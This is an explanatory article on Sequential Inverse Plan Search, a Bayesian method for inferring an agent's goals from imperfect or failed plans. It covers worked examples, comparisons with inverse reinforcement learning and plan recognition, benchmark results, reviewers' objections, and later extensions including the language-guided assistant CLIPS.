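# Sequential Inverse Plan Search and the inference of goals from imperfect plans

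## Inferring goals from people who plan imperfectly

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a character in a computer game. Psychologists study how people do this as part of theory of mind, the capacity to explain what others do by what they want and believe. Computer scientists want machines to infer goals too, mostly so that the machines can help.

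Helping people is harder when they make mistakes. Someone who sets off for the airport without a passport still wants to catch the flight. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) is a method for inferring goals in such cases. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, then at MIT, introduced it in the NeurIPS paper *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They point out that even 18-month-old infants offer help to an adult whose plan they have just seen fail. A machine with the same skill would not take a person's failure to achieve something as evidence that they never wanted it.

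The method rests on bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue their goals sensibly but with limited time, memory or computation. Its central insight, according to *Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024), is that people plan ahead only to a limited extent before committing to an action.

### A puzzle with doors, keys and gems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. An agent walks around a grid maze that contains locked doors, keys and three gems, one red, one yellow and one blue. Each key can be used only once. The agent wants exactly one of the gems, and an observer who can see the whole maze and every move has to work out which.

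Because a key works only once, a mistake can be permanent. In one maze, the agent picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. It needs two more keys from the bottom of the maze to reach the blue gem, but it ignores them. At step 19 it turns towards the first door guarding the blue gem, and by step 21 it has used its only key there. It is now closer to the blue gem but can no longer reach it or either of the other gems.

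The agent wanted the blue gem all along. To recover that from a route that never arrives, the observer can use Bayes' rule. Write g for a goal and o for the observations so far:

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / Σ P(o | g′) × P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent moves. P(o | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal g would behave this way. Dividing by the sum over every possible goal makes the results add up to one. P(g | o) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer sees the behaviour. Suppose the three gems are equally probable at first, and a certain turn in the maze has probability 0.6 for an agent who wants blue, 0.2 for yellow and 0.1 for red. The posterior for blue is then 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

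Researchers in this field accept Bayes' rule but disagree about the likelihood, which depends on a theory of how someone with a given goal behaves. In inverse planning, the observer models that person as a planner and infers which goals would have led to the observed actions.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a model of this kind against human judgement in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one of their scenes, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food, though no Mexican truck was there, and the model made the same inference. The student's detour was a sensible plan given a false belief about where the trucks were, whereas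 the agent in the maze can see everything it needs to know and still plans badly.

### Two older models of the agent

The most common way to allow for imperfect behaviour is Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that an agent knows the value of every action and picks better ones with exponentially higher probability. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to infer a reward function, a numerical score for each state of the world, from the behaviour of an expert. For an agent in state s with goal g, the probability of action a is

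P(a | s, g) = exp(α × Q(s, a)) / Z

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts perfectly. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action, from random choice at α = 0 to nearly perfect choice when α is large. Ramachandran and Amir treat each choice as independent of the others once the reward is fixed, so the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

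A Boltzmann-rational agent always knows which action is best, so its only mistakes are slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this model with a discount that multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay. If a gem worth 1 is ten steps away, a correct step has a value of about 0.35, and a step that ruins the plan has a value of 0. The correct step is then about 1.4 times as probable as the ruinous one with α = 1, and about 5.7 times as probable with α = 5.

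In the failed plan, spending the key on that door is a dead end whichever gem the agent wants, so it has value 0 under every goal. The formula has no term that makes this mistake more likely for an agent who wants the blue gem. Once the key is gone, every later action also has value 0. All actions are then equally probable under all three goals, so the observer learns nothing from watching further.

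Plan recognition as planning starts from whole routes instead of single actions. It scores each goal by how much longer the observed route makes the plan than the best plan for that goal. In the form that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for comparison, a plan p for goal g has probability

P(p | g) ∝ exp(−β × (|p| − |p*|))

where |p| is the length of the plan, |p*| is the length of the shortest plan for the same goal, and β sets how strongly the model penalises extra length. If the blue gem was 20 steps away at the start, and the best plan that includes the agent's moves so far takes 23, then with β = 1 the detour multiplies the score for blue by exp(−3), or about 0.05.

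The approach comes from Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). Their 2009 version ruled out any goal that had no optimal plan matching the observations, so a single wasted step could eliminate every candidate. The 2010 version instead ranks goals by comparing the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with that of the lowest-cost plan that does not. In their main example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six targets, with straight moves costing 1 and diagonal moves costing √2. After six steps, following the observed path adds about 3.2 to the cost of reaching target A and about 0.8 to the cost of reaching C. With β = 1, the observed path therefore has a probability of about 0.04 if the agent wants A and about 0.30 if it wants C. The agent's actual target is E, which is clearly the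 most probable goal after eleven steps, even though the path was never the shortest route to any target.

Plan recognition as planning can handle inefficient plans but not failed ones, because its score needs a complete plan that begins with the observed moves and ends at the goal. After step 21, no such plan exists for any gem. Even before then, each step away from the keys at the bottom lengthens the best remaining route to the blue gem, and so counts as evidence against blue being the goal.

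Both models also require a lot of computation. To use Boltzmann rationality, the observer must work out the value of actions throughout the maze, separately for each gem, and even this small puzzle has around 100,000 states. Ramachandran and Amir describe the calculation for a single reward function as "an expensive operation", and designed their algorithm to reuse earlier solutions where possible. Plan recognition as planning requires solving two planning problems for each goal, so Ramírez and Geffner had to solve 40 for a block-stacking task with 20 possible goals. This took an optimal planner between 20 and 35 minutes on average for each recognition problem. A fast, greedy planner took under a minute, but when given the agent's whole plan, it put the true goal among the most likely ones in only 73% of cases, against 100% for the optimal planner. An observer who wants an updated answer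 after every move must also plan again each time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to this burden on psychological grounds. It is hard to believe that a person watching someone in a maze first solves the maze perfectly for every gem.

Both models are still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as the standard choice, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) builds directly on Ramírez and Geffner's work.

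### A planner who stops early

SIPS replaces the agent who knows the best action and sometimes slips with an agent who has not finished thinking. Zhi-Xuan (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes the method as inverting a model of incremental human planning. The model produces behaviour in five steps:

1. Draw a goal from the prior, for example one of the three gems with equal probability.
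2. Draw a search budget, the number of states the agent will examine before it stops planning and acts.
3. Search for a route to the goal until the search reaches it or the budget runs out.
4. Carry out the resulting plan, even if it covers only part of the way.
5. When the plan runs out, or the agent lands in a state the plan did not anticipate, draw a new budget and search again from there.

An agent might first find a two-action plan, carry out both actions without planning further, and then search again and add three more actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote this model as a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices. Researchers can run it forward to simulate behaviour or invert it to infer the causes of behaviour.

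The puzzle is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that represents a state as a set of facts, such as whether the agent has a certain gem, and an action by the facts it requires and changes. Because the planner works on any problem in this notation, the same agent model can describe an agent walking through a maze or one stacking blocks.

In the model, an agent that has a plan follows it, with no randomness in its choice of actions. Only the goal, the planning budget and the search are random, so the agent's mistakes follow a different pattern from Boltzmann noise. A Boltzmann-rational agent that makes a mistake at one step may well correct itself at the next, whereas an agent that stopped planning too early can consistently take ten steps in the wrong direction. Together, those ten steps are strong evidence of what it intended.

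The budget follows a negative binomial distribution with parameters r and q. After each state, the planner continues with probability q, and it stops for good the r-th time it fails to continue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r = 2 and q = 0.95 in their main experiments, which gives a mean of r × q / (1 − q) = 38 states. The most probable budgets are 18 and 19 states, but about one in eight is ten or fewer and about one in thirty exceeds a hundred. With r = 1, the most probable budget would be zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose a larger r because very short plans are of little use and very long ones take too much effort.

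For the search they use A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising states first. It judges a state s by

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of getting to the state and h(s, g) is a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far the state is from the goal. Ordinary A\* always expands the state with the lowest f, meaning that it looks next at the places the agent could go from there. The SIPS version picks a state at random, with a strong preference for low values:

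P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ)

If the budget runs out first, the plan leads to the state that the search picked last.

The parameter γ controls the noise in the search. Suppose the agent has planned three steps and the heuristic estimates that the gem is five squares further on. A step towards the gem gives f = 4 + 4 = 8, and a step away gives f = 4 + 6 = 10. With γ = 1, the search picks the better state with probability 0.88. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.1, the odds against picking the worse state are about 500 million to one, so random search errors of this kind practically never happen in the maze. The agent's mistakes come mainly from a short search budget combined with a misleading heuristic.

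### Effort and competence

For the failed plan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the model agent a heuristic that measures distance through the maze but ignores doors, so a square just behind a locked door looks close to the gem. The search therefore heads straight for the door, using the key to open it, and treats the keys at the bottom as a detour. If it could examine enough states, the search would reach the next locked door, run out of promising squares and eventually try the detour. With a limit of a few dozen states, it may stop long before that. The agent then carries out the plan it has, which uses up the key.

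Earlier models of short-sighted agents gave no weight to rewards beyond a fixed horizon. The only reward in this maze is the gem, so such an agent would have no reason to go anywhere until the gem came within its horizon. A heuristic lets the short-sighted planner choose a direction before then, although the direction is sometimes wrong.

Zhi-Xuan separates two ways in which a planner can fall short. The budget represents effort, and the heuristic represents competence. A skilled planner may not bother to think for long, while a poor one may still get the right answer after thinking for a long time. The agent in the maze would have succeeded if it had examined more states or used a heuristic that counted the keys it still needed. An observer can't tell which was missing from the failed run alone, but doesn't need to, because both explanations suggest that the goal was the blue gem.

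There is some evidence that people plan this way. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review the psychological research and find that search through a tree of possible futures has become the dominant model. In one experiment, participants traced the most rewarding path through a field of disks that scrolled down a touchscreen. They preferred to look less far ahead, or to recalculate less often, rather than make their calculations less precise. That fits a small search budget with little search noise fairly well. But the same review describes experiments in which people mix planning with habits learned from past rewards, and SIPS does not model habits. It also leaves out slips in carrying out a plan and mistakes about the goal, though later versions added both.

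The paper's reviewers had doubts about the details. One NeurIPS reviewer (2020) asked what the "failures" in the negative binomial distribution represented, and objected that a suitable shape is not enough reason to choose a distribution. The same reviewer suspected that the randomised A\* could get stuck in a loop, though the budget guarantees that it stops. Another proposed a planner who can keep only a few options in memory at once, a common human limitation that the model omits. The NeurIPS area chair (2020) accepted the paper provided that the authors acknowledged a more basic limitation, which is that the observer has to assume a particular planning method and the agent may be using a different one.

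## How SIPS infers a goal, and how accurately

To calculate the posterior exactly, an observer would have to add up the probability of every plan the agent might have formed for every goal, with every possible search budget. There are far too many combinations to do this, so SIPS keeps a limited number of guesses and updates them as the agent moves, a technique known as particle filtering or sequential Monte Carlo.

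Each guess, or particle, combines one goal with one plan for reaching it. It also has a weight, which records how well it has predicted the agent's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start every particle with a goal drawn from the prior, an empty plan and a weight of 1. Each new observation then triggers four steps:

1. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample and rejuvenate them.
2. Move each particle's imaginary agent one step along its plan.
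3. If the plan no longer covers the imaginary agent's situation, extend it with a fresh search.
4. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation if the particle's prediction is right.

The share of the total weight held by the blue particles is the estimated probability that the agent wants the blue gem.

The third step saves most of the computation, because SIPS plans only as far ahead as it needs to, and few particles need new plans at any one time. In MIT's announcement of the work, *Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020), co-author Vikash Mansinghka explains the idea by saying that an observer doesn't need to think further ahead than the person they are watching.

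### Six particles in a maze

Suppose the observer has six particles, two for each gem, and the agent moves up. Both blue particles and one yellow particle predicted this. The other yellow particle and both red ones predicted a move to the right.

SIPS assumes that the observer sees each coordinate of the agent's position with a little random error, which has a standard deviation of 0.25 squares. A particle that predicted "right" is wrong by one square horizontally and one square vertically. Relative to a correct particle, its weight shrinks by a factor of

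exp(−(1² + 1²) / (2 × 0.25²)) = exp(−16) ≈ 0.0000001

The three correct particles now share almost all the weight equally. The posterior is about 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for yellow, and red is down to about one in 13 million.

The assumed error is useful even when the observer can see perfectly. A particle's plan fixes its next action, so without the assumed error, a wrong prediction would reduce the particle's weight to zero. One surprising move could then eliminate every particle. For facts that are either true or false, such as whether block A is on block B, SIPS assumes a 5% chance of misperception, so one wrong fact divides a particle's relative weight by 19.

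To decide when to resample, SIPS uses the effective sample size, a measure of how many particles still matter. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) gives the formula as

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

where the weights wᵢ add up to one. Three particles with a weight of 1/3 each give an effective sample size of 3. That is half of the six particles, above the threshold of 1/4 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set, so SIPS keeps all six. Resampling too often would add random error, because it removes some particles and copies others by chance.

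Now suppose only one of the blue particles predicts the next move correctly. The effective sample size falls to about 1 out of 6, which is below the threshold. SIPS then draws six new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and almost certainly gets six copies of that blue particle. Red and yellow now have a probability of exactly zero. Further observations can't change this, because the ordinary update extends a particle's plan but never changes its goal. If the agent turned round and walked to the red gem, SIPS would have to treat the walk as an odd route to the blue one.

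### Bringing back a discarded goal

Rejuvenation solves this problem by proposing a change to each particle after resampling. SIPS accepts or rejects the change using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to explore a probability distribution by small random steps. SIPS uses two kinds of proposal.

The first changes the goal. It favours goals that the heuristic rates as close to the agent's current position, and then simulates a new route to the proposed goal from the start of the maze. If g and s are the old goal and route, and g′ and s′ are the new ones, the probability of accepting the change is

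min(1, [Q(g) / Q(g′)] × [P(o | s′) / P(o | s)])

Q is the probability of proposing a goal, and P(o | s) is the probability of the observations if the agent took route s. Suppose all six particles are blue, but the agent is now near the red gem, so the proposal picks red with probability 0.6 and blue with 0.2. The first ratio is 1/3, which stops SIPS from favouring red merely because it proposes red often. If the new route gets one fewer move wrong than the old route, the second ratio is e¹⁶, or about 9 million, and SIPS accepts the change. If it gets one more wrong, the chance of acceptance is about one in 27 million.

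The second proposal keeps the goal and changes the plan. It picks a time close to the point where the particle's route diverged from the observed one and replans from there. A blue particle whose plan had the agent fetching the keys at the bottom of the maze can thus get a plan in which the agent goes straight to the door.

These acceptance probabilities are awkward to work out by hand, because a new plan may involve a different number of searches from the old one, so the two hypotheses may not contain the same set of random choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used Gen to calculate them. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues designed this MIT probabilistic programming system to let users customise their inference algorithms (*Gen*, 2018). *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka, 2020) explains how Gen automates the calculation.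 The user writes one program for the model, one for the proposal, and one that swaps the old choices for the new and would restore them if run again. Gen computes the acceptance probability from these programs and can detect some mistakes in them.

One NeurIPS reviewer read the source code and doubted that the method needed Gen, because the paper's code implemented most of the inference algorithm from scratch. The objection is fair for the basic particle filter, which needs little more than a planner and some multiplication. Gen helps most with rejuvenation. Zhi-Xuan later built GenParticleFilters.jl, a library that lets users check the effective sample size, resample and rejuvenate in a few lines of code.

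### What SIPS made of the failed plan

For the failed plan described earlier, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran SIPS with 30 particles per gem and rejuvenation. When the agent picked up its first key, all three gems were still plausible under SIPS's estimate. The estimate ruled out red when the agent walked past the red gem's door. It settled on blue at step 19, two steps before the agent wasted its key, and stayed there.

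Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning rated the red gem the most likely goal throughout. Because it discounts distant rewards, it gives higher probability to steps towards a nearby gem, and the red gem was the nearest. Its estimate stopped changing once the key was gone. Plan recognition as planning did not raise the probability of blue when the agent turned towards the blue gem. After the plan failed, it returned to equal odds for all three gems, even though it had already eliminated red. In a second failed run, it inferred yellow only because that was the one gem the agent could still get.

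SIPS also did better when an agent made a mistake and went back to correct it. In one maze, the agent unlocks a door as if heading for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. SIPS switched to blue soon after the agent turned back. Inverse reinforcement learning continued to favour yellow, because it models the agent as Boltzmann-rational, and such an agent may well undo a step by accident.

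To compare SIPS and inverse reinforcement learning with human judgement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten routes to a small group of people (eight according to the paper, five according to its supplement). Six of the routes involved notable mistakes or failure. Every six steps, the participants rated the probability that each gem was the goal. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the estimates from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from inverse reinforcement learning. On the route with the second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The gap is large, but it is based on a handful of people and ten routes through one type of puzzle, which the researchers had designed to highlight mistakes.

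### Accuracy and speed

The larger tests covered three other puzzles as well as Doors, Keys and Gems. In Taxi, a driver has to take a passenger to one of three places, and there are only 125 possible states. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Intrusion Detection has about 10³⁰ states and 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten computer servers.

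Two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning served as baselines. The unbiased version estimated the value of actions by sampling states at random from the whole puzzle. The oracle version received the test routes in advance and sampled only states from them. No real observer could have those routes in advance, but they gave the baseline a much better chance of finding a route to each goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the route, and the average computing time per step.

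| Puzzle | SIPS | Unbiased baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53% → 67%, 2.55 s | 33% → 92%, 0.16 s | 42% → 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 74% → 74%, 0.86 s | 33% → 33%, 154 s | 44% → 80%, 7.01 s |
| Block Words | 78% → 91%, 4.15 s | 42% → 56%, 63.6 s | 73% → 96%, 2.12 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 65% → 87%, 28.0 s | 5% → 5%, 1,069 s | 94% → 100%, 6.00 s |

SIPS easily beat the unbiased baseline on the three larger puzzles. On two of them, the baseline did no better than chance because it had not learned useful values even after 250,000 updates. On Taxi, which is small enough to solve completely, SIPS ended up well behind the baseline and took about 16 times as long. By three quarters of the way through, the oracle baseline was more accurate than SIPS on every puzzle.

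A goal can also rank first with only a slight lead. A quarter of the way through the gem mazes, SIPS gave the true gem an average probability of only 0.37, against 0.33 for a blind guess, so when it ranked the true gem first, the gem must often have been tied or narrowly ahead. Later on, SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability than the oracle baseline did. Three quarters of the way through the Intrusion Detection runs, the averages were 0.87 for SIPS and 0.53 for the baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to their model, which places the randomness in planning instead of in action. The baseline's low setting of α = 1 must also have contributed, since it amounts to assuming a very unreliable agent.

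According to MIT's announcement, SIPS was 20 to 150 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning, but that range leaves out the Taxi domain. The running times are only a rough guide, because SIPS ran in Julia on a 1.9 GHz processor and the baselines ran in Python on a 2.9 GHz one. Counting states avoids that problem. In the gem mazes, SIPS examined about 2,100 states, while the unbiased baseline made 250,000 updates.

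Plan recognition as planning is a fairer comparison, because it ran on the same machine as SIPS with the same search software. The paper's supplement reports that it was usually the most accurate method. On the flawed Intrusion Detection plans, it ranked the true goal first every time, even a quarter of the way through, while SIPS's accuracy rose from 58% to 80% as it saw more of each plan. But it took 330 seconds per step, against 27 for SIPS. In the gem mazes, the gap was smaller, at 3.1 seconds against 0.9. In most of the test puzzles, an agent cannot fail irreversibly, so these averages reveal little about the cases SIPS was built for.

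Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also switched rejuvenation off for these tests and used ten particles per goal. They found rejuvenation necessary for badly flawed plans, but it was hard to tune and could slow the method down. The Intrusion Detection results show the effect of leaving it out. Halfway through the flawed plans, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that wide is possible only if SIPS was almost certain of the true goal in about four runs out of five and had almost ruled it out in the others. The figures were the same three quarters of the way through, so the runs that had lost the true goal did not recover it.

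Mann (2021), in *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains*, trained neural networks to recognise goals in puzzles of this kind. The networks took far less time than SIPS and matched its accuracy late in a sequence of moves, provided that the training examples resembled the test examples. SIPS was more accurate early in the sequence and on unfamiliar examples. Mann suggested having a network propose hypotheses for SIPS to check.

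### The reviewers' objections

The flawed plans in the speed and accuracy tests came from the same agent model that SIPS uses for inference, with the same settings. One NeurIPS reviewer called this circular, comparing it to generating data from a statistical model, fitting that model to the data, and concluding that it is the right one for everything. Other reviewers worried about agents who plan by a different method, and one disliked that the failed plans were hand-made.

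Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded by testing SIPS on agents that did not match its model. They kept SIPS at its usual settings and gave it plans from other sources, including five people who each played 15 gem mazes and 15 rounds of Block Words. The figures are the share of runs in which SIPS ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the route.

| Source of the plans | Doors, Keys and Gems | Block Words |
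|---|---|---|
| The model, with matching settings | 73% | 87% |
| The model, with a smaller search budget (q = 0.8) | 53% | 70% |
| The model, with a noisier search (γ = 0.5) | 67% | 83% |
| Boltzmann-rational agents (α = 50) | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal agents | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Guessing would score 33% and 20%, so SIPS does not need an exact model of the agent. Wrong settings can still lower its accuracy substantially. With q = 0.8, the agent examines 8 states on average before it acts, instead of 38. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the lower score to more random behaviour, which is harder to interpret under any assumptions. But when they gave SIPS the correct value of q, its score in the gem mazes rose from 53% to 73%, so the wrong assumption caused most of that loss.

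SIPS lost more accuracy when it assumed the wrong heuristic. In Block Words, it normally assumes that the agent estimates how much work each part of the goal still requires. When it assumed instead that the agent just counts the unfinished parts, its score on agents using the better heuristic fell from 77% to 33%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open whether an observer needs a good model of other people's heuristics, but this result suggests that it does, at least in Block Words.

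The human results are encouraging, but they don't test SIPS on human failure. According to the supplement, the experimenters saved a player's moves once the player had reached the goal, and players could abandon a puzzle that had become impossible. The sample therefore seems to contain only successful plans. A reviewer asked whether the players had made mistakes and backtracked, or had planned almost perfectly. In the mazes, SIPS scored about the same on people as on optimal agents, as you would expect if most of the players had planned well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported no results for the older methods on the same plans, so the test can't show that SIPS infers people's goals more accurately than those methods.

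Reviewers also objected that SIPS assumes an action always has the same result. The mathematical model allows for chance, and an agent that replans after a surprise can cope with some of it. But the search treats every outcome as certain, and all the test puzzles were deterministic. SIPS also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the puzzle works, so it does not model a person who misunderstands the rules. The NeurIPS area chair judged that the new results answered the concerns about mismatch "to an extent".

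Later researchers have tried to avoid choosing the agent's limitations in advance. *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates how limited an agent's memory is as it acts, using one particle filter inside another, although the observer must still know the general form of the forgetting. *GRAIL* (2026) uses no planner and learns from demonstrations how agents behave, including their systematic mistakes. In its tests on imperfect behaviour, it beat methods that assume agents are close to optimal. It needs examples of that behaviour, whereas SIPS can start with only a description of the puzzle and a guess about how people plan.

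## More kinds of mistake, more goals, and instructions in words

The agent in the original SIPS model makes mistakes only by planning badly. People also get confused about their goals and fumble their actions. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the model.

### Confused goals and slips

Their example of a confused goal is an agent who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks and builds "paer" instead. At each step, the intended word has a small probability of becoming scrambled, and a scrambled word has the same probability of turning back. The best-fitting probability was 0.2, so an agent who gets confused stays confused for five steps on average. An agent slips with probability 0.05, doing something else at random even though it knows what to do next. The observer still uses the SIPS particle filter to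 infer the original goal.

Alanqary and colleagues compared the model's estimates with those of people, whom they paid more for accurate guesses. In the first experiment, they analysed answers from 18 people who watched 16 animated runs through Doors, Keys and Gems. Some runs were optimal. Others contained slips, short-sighted plans that the agent later corrected, or plans that put the gem permanently out of reach. The model's estimates correlated with the average human answer at 0.87. In one run, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. People recognised red as the goal as soon as that door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. The model also inferred red at that point, whereas a Boltzmann-rational model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

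The second experiment used Block Words, with five candidate words per puzzle and 27 people in the analysis. The correlation was 0.86. When the agent built "paer", people settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", because turning the tower upside down to spell "reap" takes four moves, while rebuilding it as "pear" takes six.

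To see which kinds of mistake mattered, the researchers removed them from the model one at a time. In the gem puzzle, where they did not model confused goals, a version without planning mistakes did much worse on bad plans, and a version without slips did much worse on slips. The full model matched people best overall in both puzzles, but simpler models did slightly better on runs where the only mistakes were slips. In Block Words, simpler models also did slightly better on planning mistakes, because the agent usually had to undo only one or two actions, which a slip explains just as well.

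These correlations are somewhat inflated for all the models, because the researchers tuned each one to agree with the same people they tested it on. The full model still led under most other settings. Participants did not always notice the mistakes they were allowing for. When a run contained a mistake, 81% of them noticed it in the gem puzzle and 70% in Block Words, and they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

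### Goals that nobody listed

In all of these tests, the observer starts with a short list of possible goals, which someone watching a friend walk into the kitchen would not have. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the list from Block Words. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities per puzzle. An observer who simulates a planner for every word has to do computation for each of them at every step.

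Open-ended SIPS thinks of goals as it goes along. After each action, it does the following:

1. Propose a few new words that would complete a partial word already on the table.
2. Simulate an agent with each new goal from the start, and weight the goal by how well it explains the actions so far.
3. Update the weights of the older guesses using the latest action.
4. Resample to get back to the original number of guesses, and merge duplicates.

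Suppose the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", which makes "pink" an obvious goal to propose. If the agent then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" still looks like a natural completion of "ink", but someone who wanted to spell it would be unlikely to cover the "p". The simulated planner gives that move a low probability, so "pink" drops out of the candidate goals. As in rejuvenation, SIPS also corrects for how often it proposes each goal.

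The model of the agent is different too. The original agent formed a plan and followed it exactly. The newer one keeps an estimate, Q̂(s, a), of how much it will cost to reach the goal from state s if it starts with action a. As it goes, it searches a limited number of nearby states, corrects its estimates, and keeps them for next time, a technique called real-time heuristic search. It then picks an action with probability

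P(a | s) ∝ exp(−β × Q̂(s, a))

With β = 1, an action that seems to take two more steps than the best one is about 0.14 times as likely. This adds Boltzmann noise to actions again, but the agent now relies on rough local estimates instead of the correct values. The agent can still be badly wrong about which action is best, and the observer doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle first.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method against 100 people, who typed guesses as they watched and could delete them later. Each of the 16 puzzles had 50 viewers. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of guesses from 0 to 1. Random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. Open-ended SIPS scored 0.35 against people at its best, exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and the proposals without any inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The differences are modest. The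 best match came from a version that tracked only two guesses at a time, averaged over many runs.

The errors are more persuasive than the averages. Some puzzles misled observers with opening moves that seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another. In one of them, people and the two-guess version kept favoring "atom" and "custom" because of the misleading start. In another puzzle, most people missed "chump" until the last step, as did the two-guess version. Exact inference, which considered every word from the start, gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier.

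Considering fewer goals also saves a lot of time. The table shows the computing time per observed action and the average probability of the true word. "Local" means a plain outward search from the current state, updated every other step, and "A\*" means a guided search at every step.

| Method | Search | Seconds per action | Probability of true word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Local | 7.31 | 0.153 |
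| Exact inference | A\* | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 guesses | Local | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 guesses | Local | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 guesses | A\* | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Proposals only, 20 guesses | None | 0.001 | 0.147 |

With two guesses and a local search, open-ended SIPS was about 90 times faster than exact inference and slightly more accurate. An approximation can be more accurate because exact inference is only as good as its model of the agent, and the proposals probably helped by favouring words that continued what was already on the table. Single runs with two guesses are unreliable, though, because the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.07 with 20 guesses.

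Models with larger search budgets matched human guesses better, and A\* matched them slightly worse than the plain local search. These results don't fit easily with the original idea of SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not simulate the details of someone else's search when there are so many goals to consider. But an agent can undo any mistake in Block Words, so the results don't settle what people do when they watch a plan fail permanently.

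The weak point is the source of the proposals. The researchers wrote rules for deciding which partial word to complete, and used letter statistics to complete it. When the two-guess version completed a random stack of blocks instead, its overlap with people fell from 0.35 to 0.29, below that of exact inference. Using the method in a kitchen would require similar statistics about which household tasks go together, which the researchers hope to extract from language models.

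### Instructions that leave things out

People rarely spell out everything they want when they ask for help. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which combines what a person says with what they do. In one of their examples, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out from the plates how many to get.

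CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for both of them and mentions only a few important actions from it. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan and lists the short commands that could summarise part of it. A language model then estimates how likely someone would be to phrase each command in the words the person used. Adding up over the commands gives the probability of the sentence for that goal, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence from the person's actions:

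P(g | actions, words) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) × P(words | g)

Suppose there are four equally probable goals, with these invented likelihoods:

| Goal | Three plates | The request | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates, forks and knives for two | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Plates, forks and knives for three | 0.3 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Plates, forks and knives for four | 0.1 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Plates and bowls for three | 0.3 | 0.001 | under 1% |

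The request rules out the bowls but is equally likely for any number of diners. The plates make three the best guess.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals by probability. Suppose fetching a fourth fork wastes two steps if nobody needs it and saves two if somebody does. Fetching it would add about one step on average (0.76 × 2 − 0.24 × 2), so the assistant stops at three. The same rule can make CLIPS cautious, as when a player asked for a red door and there were two. It opened the one that led to both of the gems the player might want.

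An assistant of this kind must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's goal. If it has stood still and assumes that it was following the person's joint plan, it may conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs using only the person's actions and words.

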